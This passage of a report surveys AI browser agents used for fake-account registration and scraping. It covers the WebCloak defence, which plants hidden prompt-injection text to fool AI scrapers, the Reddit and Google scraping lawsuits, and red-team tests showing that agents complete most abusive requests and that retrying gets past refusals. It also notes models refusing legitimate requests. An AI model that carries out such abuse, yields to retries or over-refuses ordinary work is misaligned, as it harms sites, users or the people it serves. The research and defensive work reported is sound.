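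The market also existed years before the first commercial browser agents. *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined software that opened accounts automatically. It appears to be the source of the estimate of $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year that Ousat and colleagues quote for solving services. At ten cents per account, the 49 million accounts in the SIMCARTEL case would have brought in about $4.9 million for one network over its whole life, close to the bottom of that annual range.

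### AI that writes and scripts that browse

AI changed what people could post from fake accounts before it changed how they opened the accounts. AkiraBot, which the security company SentinelOne described in April 2025, is an early example of combining a language model with older automation. Its operators used it to advertise search-ranking services through websites' contact forms and chat windows. An OpenAI model wrote a different message for each site, which made the spam harder to filter than a single repeated message. Conventional software opened the pages, filled in the forms and handled the CAPTCHAs. SentinelOne found that AkiraBot had targeted more than 400,000 websites and posted on at least 80,000 of them.

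AkiraBot mostly filled in contact forms rather than opening accounts, but operators of fake accounts divide the work similarly. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several other networks of fake accounts. One customer built a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The customer used Claude to help write the platform's account-management software, fake news stories and fabricated dossiers.

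The Malaysian platform also put each account through a warm-up period, so that it would look like an ordinary user's before the operators used it. Sites often restrict what new accounts can do, and a warm-up period can outlast those restrictions. But warming up takes time, which a site can use to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. In another network that Anthropic found, which promoted about 70 fake news sites, most of the 250 or more commenting accounts were created in the same two months.

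AI companies also have to defend their own sign-up pages against people who can pay to get around phone verification. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators working for Iranian state bodies used foreign phone numbers to register and verify Claude accounts. Someone in Bangladesh who produced fake news in bulk rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection.

### Have agents registered accounts in bulk?

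There is plenty of published evidence from 2026 of bulk registration and of AI use, but very little of browser agents registering accounts in bulk. Anthropic's descriptions of the Malaysian network and the fake news sites cover the writing, the management software and the evasion of detection, but don't include an agent filling in sign-up forms.

The closest criminal case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). A group that Google links to China tried to gain access to AI models with an ordinary, publicly available script that registers premium accounts with an AI provider and cancels them immediately. The script's makers say it handles the whole process, including the CAPTCHA and text-message verification. Google says groups like this one want anonymous access to the best models, and that free trials help to pay for it.

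The same Google publication documents Android malware that sends a description of the victim's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google believes the malware's makers designed it for many kinds of task, but reports no use of it to open accounts.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody is using AI agents to open fake accounts. An AI company can see what a customer asks its model to do, but often can't see which accounts appear on other companies' sites. A site's operator can see the new accounts but may not know that an agent opened them, especially if it used an ordinary browser. If the abuser runs an open model on private hardware, no AI company sees the requests. Arkose Labs found agents on its customers' registration, login and checkout pages in the third quarter of 2026, but many were acting for real people.

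The clearest example of an agent registering accounts in bulk comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. It opened in January 2026 and soon reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the cloud-security company Wiz, then announced that he had registered 500,000 of them with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026). Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind all the accounts (Fortune, 2026).

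Nagli's demonstration mainly exposed a weakness in Moltbook's registration process. According to The Daily Wire's *Did AI social network Moltbook need humans after all*, he said that anyone could register millions of agents "with a simple loop and no rate limiting". A script can run such a loop, so the agent's ability to read pages wasn't needed. A rate limit would have slowed him down, whatever software he used. So would a phone check, since 500,000 verifications would have cost about $40,000 even at the Russian price of eight cents each.

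## Scraping: the WebCloak study of AI agents as scrapers

Scraping public pages requires no account, so phone checks and second factors don't stop it. For a long time, the main practical obstacle was the work of writing a scraper and keeping it running. A traditional scraper finds data by its label or position in a page's code. For example, a programmer sees that a shop puts each price in an element with a particular name, and writes a rule that copies whatever that element contains. If the shop renames the element, the scraper returns nothing. If the shop puts delivery charges there instead, the scraper may collect those until someone notices, because it doesn't check whether what it copies is a price.

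A language model handles redesigns better because it can use the meaning of the page. A number with a currency sign, next to a product's name and above a "buy" button, is probably the price, whatever its label in the page's code.

### Thirty-two AI scrapers on saved pages

In *WebCloak*, a paper from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much AI agents help someone copy a site's content without permission. They considered an attacker with modest skills and a small budget who relies on ready-made AI tools. Earlier security research on web agents had mostly studied malicious pages that trick an agent, whereas in this study the agent's own user causes the harm.

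The researchers saved 237 pages from 50 busy sites, including shops, travel sites and design portfolios, and marked the 10,895 images that a scraper should find. Each scraper had to list the web address of every image. Two scores describe the result:

recall = correct images found ÷ all correct images on the page

precision = correct images found ÷ everything the scraper returned

The 32 variants were 19 language models that wrote a scraping script on request, five crawlers with built-in language models, and eight browser agents. In a first trial on five pages, more than four-fifths of the variants found at least some images. The browser agents did worst as a group. One found almost every image, but most found few or none. Those that worked only from screenshots typically got lost after a few steps. The tools that succeeded read the page's code and used the model to interpret it. These models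 were from 2024 and 2025, and agents have since become much better at working from screenshots.

Li and colleagues then ran the best tool of each type on all the pages.

| Type of tool | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Tokens per page | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | 78.5 | about 10,000 | 1.5 to 4 minutes |
| Crawler with a built-in model | 71.0 | 81.7 | about 32,500 | 2 minutes |
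| Browser agent | 60.4 | 88.8 | about 15,000 | 4 minutes |

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the browser agent costs about 1.5 cents a page, or $15,000 for a million pages. A script uses tokens only when the model writes or repairs it, so for bulk copying from one site, AI is more useful for writing the scraper than for reading the pages. The script still breaks when the site changes, but replacing it now takes minutes. Five novices using the AI tools needed between one and a half and four minutes per site, while five experts who coded by hand averaged 31 minutes and got worse results. The groups were tiny, but the experts took at least seven times as long on average.

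The paper's best-known result is that its defence cut recall from 88.7% to zero. The 88.7% is the average for the three leading tools over 27 pages from five sites, which Li and colleagues chose because scrapers did especially well there. This choice was a reasonable way to give the defence a hard test, but the resulting figure overstates how much the tools usually get. When they tested the defence on the full set, recall without protection was between 54% and 63%, slightly lower than in the table above.

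### How the defence works

The saved pages averaged 332,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that a model such as GPT-4o could process at once. AI scrapers therefore use ordinary software to first shorten each page, often to between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the model interprets only what remains. That software is built for standard page code, so most AI scrapers still depend on a page's structure.

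WebCloak, the defence, interferes with both stages. It gives the image elements random names that change with each visit, and a small program in the visitor's browser restores the pictures. It also adds text that people can't see, which might tell a model that an image is only a placeholder or that the site forbids extraction. One model writes these messages, another acts as the scraper, and WebCloak keeps the messages that work best. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text planted to influence a model. It is usually an attack on agents, but here the site uses it to protect itself.

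With WebCloak on, none of the three tools found any images, either on the 27 pages or on the full set. In smaller tests on text and audio, recall also fell to zero. Simpler defences did much worse. Scrambling all of a page's code stopped the AI-written script, but the crawler still found 95.3% of the images and the browser agent 74.6%, because both read the page after the browser had unscrambled it. Plain warnings addressed to AI left recall between 58% and 82%.

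Li and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. When the defence renamed every image element in the same way, a model that analysed the page could write a new script that recovered 52.3% of the images, compared with 0.13% when the names were random. Attackers who knew how all of WebCloak worked and explained it to their tools never recovered more than 1.58% of the images.

These results apply to the kind of attacker the researchers assumed. The researchers concede that a determined expert could work out the restoration program for a single page by hand, though doing this for a whole site would take a lot of work. A more serious limit is that none of the three tools in the main tests relied on screenshots alone. The pictures have to be visible to people, so an agent that is good at reading the rendered page can see them too. Such agents were too clumsy to be a threat when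 Li and colleagues ran their tests, but a site owner shouldn't assume that the zero result still holds for the models of late 2026.

### What WebCloak costs visitors

The restoration program takes about 0.05 seconds to run, and the average page file grows from 0.69 to 0.83 megabytes. Li and colleagues call the effect on loading times negligible, citing an increase of 0.88 seconds. According to their results table, that was the added wait before anything appeared in Chrome on a Mac. The largest item on the page took 4.5 seconds longer to appear, or 17 seconds instead of about 12.5. On Windows, the largest item took only about a second longer. They timed just five pages, so a site would need to run its own test.

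Thirty-five volunteers compared protected pages with the originals. About nine in ten disagreed with each suggestion that the protected page looked different, worked worse or was slower.

WebCloak could mislead blind visitors, because it puts some of its misleading text in the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. A blind shopper could hear that a photograph is unavailable when it is on the page. Search engines also use these descriptions to index images, so a shop might lose visitors who would have found it through image search.

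The site owner also needs about three minutes of computing per page to generate the hidden text, so the method suits a catalogue better than a news feed. In a preliminary simulation, the old text still protected a page after its images had changed, which would reduce the computing needed.

### Server load and lost value

WebCloak protects content, but the site still has to send every page a scraper requests, and each page is now slightly larger. Server load depends on the number of requests, not on how much the scraper extracts. In a lawsuit, Reddit (2025) alleges that three companies scraped almost three billion pages of Google search results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. That is nearly 2,500 pages a second. At four minutes a page, this would have required about 600,000 browser agents working at once, so conventional software almost certainly did it.

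Publishers can lose value from far fewer requests, because an AI company can copy an article once and use it to answer thousands of readers who then never visit the publisher. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Only 1% of visits with a summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and searches that trigger a summary may often be simple questions that need no click. Still, a gap this large would worry publishers that depend on advertising.

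Copying can also reduce what a site earns from licensing its content. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) says Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for a content licence. That licence is worth less if others can get the same posts without paying Reddit.

### Personal data and *When LLMs Go Online*

Scraping can also harm people who have no connection with the site's business. Li and colleagues mention Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the web on a large scale to build a facial-recognition database. Clearview did this without browser agents, but agents can make it easier to gather information about one person from many pages.

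In *When LLMs Go Online*, a USENIX Security paper, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tested what AI agents with web tools could do for an attacker who wants to exploit personal data. The researchers gave the agents three tasks: collecting personal details, writing posts that impersonate someone, and writing phishing emails tailored to the recipient.

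In the best case, 95.9% of the personal details the agents collected were correct. This figure is precision, so it measures how far an attacker could trust the details the agents found, but not how many they missed. Evaluators judged 93.9% of the impersonation posts authentic, and the agents' work raised the click rate on links in phishing emails by 46.67%. The collected details are useful for both impersonation and phishing because a message is more convincing if it mentions a real employer or colleague. Kim and colleagues also found the safeguards in commercial models inadequate.

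*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models with web access could retrieve and analyse social media accounts directly. This creates a similar risk, because it gives commercial or political groups a cheap way to profile users in bulk.

At least in Europe, publishing personal data doesn't allow others to use it however they like. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people must still be able to correct or withdraw their data. Withdrawal is hard to enforce once a model has been trained on the data, because the model may repeat it after the original page is gone.

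### Who obeys robots.txt

Sites use robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages, and these requests have become far more common. *terms.txt* cites a study of the web pages in common AI training collections. In April 2023, almost none restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

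It is harder to establish how often crawlers honour the request. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how often bots that declared their identity fetched and obeyed them. Compliance varied by category of bot. GreyNoise found that Anthropic's genuine crawler regularly requested the file, but a crawler can request the file without obeying it.

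Compliance by browser agents is even harder to measure. *Out of Sight* (2026) notes that robots.txt relies on crawlers identifying themselves and complying voluntarily, and that agents get around both by using ordinary browser sessions. Such a visit looks like a person's in a server's log, so nobody can count it as a breach. Someone who sends an agent to read one article may also reasonably doubt that a rule written for crawlers applies.

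A US court ruled in December 2025, in a case the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI, that ignoring robots.txt doesn't amount to breaking a digital lock. Sookman (2025) describes it as the first decision on this point in AI copyright litigation. The court let Ziff Davis pursue other claims, including that the output of OpenAI's models infringes copyright, so a company that ignores robots.txt can still be liable for what it does with the pages.

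### Caps, logins, payment and decoys

Other defences put something behind the request, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Defence | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers that identify themselves and comply | All other crawlers, and agents in ordinary browsers |
| Volume cap | Server load and fast copying | Slow or widely spread copying, or one look at one person's profile |
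| Login | Anonymous reading | Scrapers with fake or stolen accounts |
| Paid access | Lost income, if the copier is willing to pay | Anyone who can still copy the pages free |
| Decoy page | Nothing directly, but it can reveal who copied it | The copying itself |
| WebCloak | Copying by ready-made AI tools | Server load and skilled attackers |

A scraper can evade a volume cap on public pages by spreading its requests over many addresses, and a cap on logins has the same weakness. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) argues that rate limits, CAPTCHAs and existing proof-of-work puzzles are not enough to slow down modern agents.

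Requiring a login is a stronger defense because the site can count the pages each account loads and close accounts that load too many. However, it makes casual readers sign up and usually hides the pages from search engines. A site that depends on search traffic may lose more readers because of the login than it would have lost because of scraping.

Payment can work when the buyer is a large company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, as Reddit's licence shows, but it is less practical for small sites. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are using as a licensing system, and proposes a protocol that would let agents agree to a site's terms and pay. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy is a smaller step. It adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI training and the use of pages as input to AI answers. A site can ask to stay in search results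 and out of training, but the line is only a request. A payment protocol would also need a way to block agents that don't pay, or they would have little reason to do so.

The price may not deter buyers, either. SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's results and sells them, charges about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown. Google's own service costs $5, but it allows only 10,000 searches a day, has closed to new customers and will shut on 1 January 2027. SerpApi's customers apparently pay more because Google won't sell them the volume they want.

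Decoys are most useful as evidence. Reddit compares its decoy to the marked banknotes police use to trace a robber. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) reports that Reddit planted a post only Google's crawler could see, and that the post appeared in answers from Perplexity's AI search engine within hours. If the account is right, the text must have passed through Google. The decoy didn't stop the scraping, but it gave Reddit specific evidence to take to court.

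### The Reddit and Google lawsuits

Both companies rely on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Congress wrote it with pirated films and software in mind. The question now is whether a system that keeps bots off a public page counts as such a measure.

Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. It alleges that they took Reddit posts from Google's results by getting past SearchGuard, the system Google uses to block automated searches. It doesn't allege that they got past Reddit's own defences. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity replied that buying scraped data isn't circumvention and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing.

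At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York allowed the main claims to proceed. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that he accepted SearchGuard as a measure that controls access to copyrighted work, but dismissed a claim against SerpApi under a related provision. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) adds that he found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented the measure, because it set the terms of the searches and ran them. If that view prevails, a company that uses a scraping service could be liable as well as the service.

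Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 over the same system and has lost twice so far. On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results, because the DMCA doesn't protect material that has no copyright. She let Google try again over content it licenses from others, such as images beside the results. Google filed a new complaint in August, which Southern (2026) covers in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. She dismissed that too on 9 November, mainly because Google hadn't shown that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard.

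Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint once more, or the case would end for good. He stresses that the judge hasn't ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

The two judges reached different results on very similar facts. Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) attributes this to differences in the evidence about licences. Reddit's agreement with Google names specific prohibited uses, while Google at first mentioned its licences only in general terms. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google added the Reddit licence to its second complaint and Gonzalez Rogers still found it insufficient. Higher courts may have to settle the disagreement.

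Neither judge has ruled on the facts. At this stage, a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. According to Novaknown, Gonzalez Rogers accepted on that basis that imitating ordinary browsers and solving CAPTCHAs with software can count as circumvention. A publisher protecting its own copyrighted articles could therefore have a stronger case than Google, which was protecting mostly links and other people's work.

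### The case for leaving public pages open

In a blog post quoted in an April 2026 press release, SerpApi (2026) responds to Reddit that the site's users posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wants to make money from their work. SerpApi makes money from it too, but others with no stake in the business share the concern. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) argues that companies are putting up barriers on the open web so they can charge AI firms, and that these barriers also lock out everyone else. He adds that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, and that Google built its own business on scraping.

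Researchers and archivists have good reason to worry about this, because much of their work depends on automated reading. Ousat and colleagues used it for their scan of sites that use CAPTCHAs, and *WebCloak* depends on copies of commercial pages. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* mentions a study that needed archived files to find how many news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawler at the end of 2023. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* describes AI browsing as a new way to collect research data now that platforms have restricted their official data feeds, though it also warns about profiling.

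This is a strong argument against treating every bot check as a copyright lock, since a rule that covers SerpApi could also cover a university that gets past the same check. It is weaker against volume caps, because a site could set a cap high enough for most academic studies but far below the volume Reddit alleges, and charge or block anyone who wants more. Personal data needs separate rules, because an agent can do harm with a single profile page, and no reasonable cap would stop it from reading one.

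## Whether agents refuse: tests of browser agents asked to commit abuse

The company that makes an agent could stop some abuse before it reaches a site's defences or a court, by training its model to refuse or by closing the customer's account. Published refusal rates vary widely, partly because the testers asked agents to do different things.

### hCaptcha's test of five agents

In October 2025, hCaptcha's threat analysts tested five hosted agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers, guessing discount codes, resetting another person's password and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The testers asked in plain English first and tried again if the agent refused. *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports that the agents attempted "nearly every malicious request".

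| Agent | Cases | Completed | Refusals overcome by retrying | Refused for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 89 | 81 | 15 | 2 |

The agents completed 91% of the cases and kept refusing in only two. They refused at first in up to 15 others, so they turned down between 17% and 19% of the initial requests. This rate is still low, but it would stop some casual users who give up at the first refusal.

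hCaptcha's scoring isn't fully consistent. It counts all 36 of Claude's and Manus's cases as completed, but also says that only a missing feature prevented completion in seven of them. Excluding those seven would lower the total number of completed cases from 81 to 74, but the agents would still have refused very little.

Some of the scenarios are abusive only in context, since a person might, for example, reset a friend's password with permission. hCaptcha published brief notes from its testers but didn't pair each abusive task with a harmless version, so readers can't tell whether the agents would have treated the two differently.

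hCaptcha also sells a remedy. Its account of the test ends by recommending its enterprise product, which detects browser agents and analyses what visitors seem to be trying to do. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, presented the results on the trade site SecurityBrief and recommended the same kind of analysis. Wolffarth is the general manager of hCaptcha's enterprise business. The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings too, but both articles rely on the one test and add no independent support.

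### Counting refusals and failures separately

An agent that doesn't complete a harmful task may have refused it, or may have tried and failed. The Claude model that kept getting stuck on PyPI's CAPTCHA, for instance, hadn't refused its task. The distinction matters because a more capable model will probably fail less often, but it won't necessarily refuse more often.

In *SafeArena*, an early academic test of web agents, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) wrote 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one, for copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. The harmful tasks covered misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. To separate refusal from failure, the researchers recorded whether, on each attempt, the agent refused at once, refused partway through, tried and failed, or completed the task.

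Human reviewers judged two of the agents on the 150 human-written harmful tasks. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of them, mostly partway through, and completed 6%. The one built on Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, refused under 1% and completed 22%. The Qwen agent attempted nearly all the tasks but failed at most of them, so its completion rate alone could make it seem safer than it was.

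The results also depend on how researchers measure task completion. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of all 250 harmful tasks according to an AI judge, but 22.8% according to an automatic check of the final web page. Tur and colleagues call such checks brittle because they can miss a harmful message that the agent words differently or posts elsewhere. By the same automatic check, GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the harmless tasks, so its safety training reduced completions by about a third at most.

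A persistent person could overcome even Claude's refusals. Tur and colleagues took 49 tasks that Claude had initially refused, and a human tester got it to complete all of them, in 1.26 attempts on average. Like hCaptcha's retries, this result suggests that agents' refusals in 2025 mainly deterred people who didn't try again.

A November 2026 test offers a more careful way to allow for failure. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, gave web agents 160 harmful requests from a malicious user, with goals such as spreading bias or misinformation and committing cybercrime. Each request had a harmless twin that required the same operations on the same page. If an agent completed neither, the researchers put that down to lack of ability and left the pair out:

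attack success rate = harmful tasks completed ÷ (all harmful tasks − pairs left out)

Suppose an agent completes 10 of 100 harmful tasks and fails both versions of another 30. Its attack success rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. Including the 30 tasks it couldn't do anyway would lower the rate to 10% and make the agent look safer.

On this measure, Gemini Computer Use carried out 1.45% of the harmful requests and Claude Computer Use 9.59%. Wu and colleagues also tried six configurations of open-source agents with each of seven models. The average rate was 3.25% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.52% with GPT-5.2, but 32% with the older GPT-4o and 58% with Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model.

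The rate also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the same seven models, it was 8.48% in Agent-E and 43.49% in Skyvern 2.0. A developer that trains its model to refuse therefore can't be sure how often it will refuse inside another company's product. The researchers' follow-up experiments suggest that a harness is safer if it examines the user's intention closely and has the model consider the risks before acting.

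### Why the tests disagree

In hCaptcha's test, neither Claude nor Gemini maintained any refusal, while Wu and colleagues found that each carried out fewer than one in ten harmful requests. Although the two publications are a year apart, newer models can't fully explain the gap, because the Claude model that Wu and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025, the same month as hCaptcha's test.

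The choice of requests probably explains more. A request to post a biased statement contains the harmful words, so a model can recognise it from the wording alone. hCaptcha's scenarios often used ordinary parts of a site, such as the password-reset form or the box for discount codes, and the harm depended on whose account it was or how many codes the agent tried. These scenarios are also closer to the abuses that websites complain about.

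Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within a single set of tasks in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, which tested agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. The tasks came from real violations of Chinese law and regulations, including fraud, harassment, fake reviews and mass reporting of rivals. The researchers ran 50 tasks on a physical phone with real apps. A person had to approve every action, and blocked the final harmful one, such as pressing "send".

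| Model | Refused (%) | Completed (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 6 | 18 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0 | 96 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 refused most of these requests, which shows that a developer can get a capable agent to do so. The two open models never refused, and unlike Qwen in the 2025 test, they rarely failed at the tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but it shows that an agent's lack of skill offers little protection against abuse once its developer improves the agent.

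In a larger test of the agents' first response, Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks but 1.4% of the fraud tasks. ByteDance's Seed refused 11.5% and 2.8%, respectively. Sun and colleagues think the rates differ because insults and threats are obvious in the request, whereas many scams involve only an ordinary message or a contact address.

Models may fail to refuse harmful requests even when they can recognise the harm. GUI-Owl correctly identified 68.8% of the harmful requests when the researchers asked it only to judge them, but it refused none when given such requests as tasks. Training an agent to carry out instructions on a screen evidently doesn't train it to refuse requests that it can recognise as harmful in a conversation.

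Some of the tasks, such as mass liking or mass reporting, were harmful only in bulk, which makes the study especially relevant to web abuse. For safety reasons, the researchers counted a bulk task as complete after two actions, so the results show that the agents would start these tasks, but not that they would have continued across thousands of accounts.

### The developers' safeguards

Developers have other safeguards besides the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes three for the company's first browser agent: refusing high-risk tasks, asking for confirmation before critical actions, and actively monitoring for threats. OpenAI kept these controls in Operator's successor and added more, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

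Confirmation prompts mainly protect customers from their own agent. If the agent is about to buy the wrong flight, the customer can stop it, but someone using the agent to defraud others will approve the action.

OpenAI also designed Operator to hand the browser back to the user at logins and CAPTCHAs. This is a small inconvenience for a single task but a serious obstacle to bulk abuse. If each handover took 20 seconds, 10,000 sign-ups would take about 56 hours of a person's time. The agents in *Broken Gates*, however, typed in the passwords themselves.

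hCaptcha wants stricter rules, under which agents would always refuse to reset other people's passwords or attempt a CAPTCHA. An agent usually can't verify whose account it is looking at, so a strict ban on resets would also affect people helping a relative. For CAPTCHAs, a handover would prevent much of the bulk abuse without leaving honest customers stuck.

A developer can also use a classifier, a separate model that screens requests for signs of misuse before they reach the agent. Tur and colleagues suggest this for harmful requests like the ones they tested, but warn that some attacks could get past it. Like the agent, a classifier that reads only the request has difficulty recognizing misuse when the wording is innocent.

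Where these checks take effect depends on the product. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, the model receives a screenshot and a record of recent actions, and returns a proposed next action. Other software then carries it out. A check can run before anything happens on the site, but a customer who writes that software can leave the check out. Google can still refuse or monitor requests at its end.

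In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests to its agents, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the launch, OpenAI said it had also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models. Each company compared its new model with its own earlier ones, so the results don't show which company's agents refuse more.

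Models that refuse more often can also refuse legitimate requests by mistake. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Comet, a browser agent, made the same kind of mistake when it refused to log in to the researchers' own test pages.

### What developers report about bans

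If an agent doesn't refuse, or refuses too late, the developer can still close the user's account. It is hard to tell how many bans involve web abuse. Anthropic sorts the cases in its September 2026 threat assessment into seven areas, such as cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud, none of which is web abuse. It also says it chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

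Several of them, however, involve fake accounts or scraping. One Russian-speaking criminal group ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Its bots signed up on exchanges and marketplaces, got through the CAPTCHA, email and identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. It is unclear from the description whether an AI agent or a conventional script operated the browser.

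The clearest case of scraping by AI agents comes from a Chinese-speaking espionage group, which ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, including public US military and government pages and social media profiles. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group, which had also broken into companies' systems.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts linked to Iranian security agencies under its rules against non-consensual surveillance, misinformation and use from unsupported countries. One unit had used Claude to build a browser extension that harvested the identities of social media users in bulk. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the company's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Much of the code in a harvesting tool resembles that of an ordinary extension, and the finished tool can run without Claude.

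Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to study. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, which fits the expectation that agents are more useful to criminals after a login than at the login form.

People are sometimes banned by mistake. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700, or 3%. The low share could mean that most bans were justified, or that the company is reluctant to reverse its decisions.

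A ban also does little if the customer can easily get another account. Okta found an unofficial market that sells access to AI models at 70% to 90% below subscription prices. Other abusers use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. Anthropic reported that one French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, who may lose access when the developer blocks the key.

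### Whether safeguards at the model are enough

Websites would have much less to worry about if every agent refused to help with abuse, but an agent often can't recognise abuse from a single request. Someone who asks it to log in to a shop may own the account, be helping a parent, or have bought the password from a criminal. The username, password and login page look the same in all three cases. If an agent refused every such request to avoid helping some thieves, it would be useless for many ordinary errands.

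Getting agents to refuse is harder when a task has several steps. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks in which every step looks legitimate but the combination is harmful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, carried out 73.63% of them when it ran on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder. The researchers concluded that training the model to behave well doesn't reliably make the agent safe.

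A developer can partly solve this problem by looking at a customer's requests over time. Five hundred logins with different usernames in an afternoon are hard to explain innocently, even though each one reveals little by itself. If the customer tries a few passwords on each of many sites, the developer may notice an attack that no single site could see. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over several AI accounts or companies, much as credential stuffers spread their attempts over many IP addresses.

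Open models are a harder problem because people can run them without the developer's service. The abuser controls the model, its instructions and the software around it, and the developer has no account to ban. One consumer graphics card was enough for Sun and colleagues to run GUI-Owl, which took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person. Even when a developer can ban a user, the ban may come too late. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to build a national surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the ban didn't shut the system down because the finished version runs on local models.

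The main reply is that refusals are a real obstacle for most people who use agents, who choose hosted products such as Atlas or Comet because they work without setup. Criminals seem to value hosted models too, since they steal keys and buy unofficial access even though open models are free. Buying unofficial access is also risky. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

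Refusals can also make abuse more expensive, because the abuser may have to pay for refused attempts. Sun and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs about 12 cents with GPT-5.4 and 21.5 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the completion rates on the physical phone, a completed task would cost about $2 with GPT-5.4 and 25 cents with Gemini. The true gap is probably smaller, because they assume that every attempt uses the full 30 steps, and a refusal often ends sooner. GPT-5.4's refusals would still make it a poor choice for someone who wants thousands of fake reviews.

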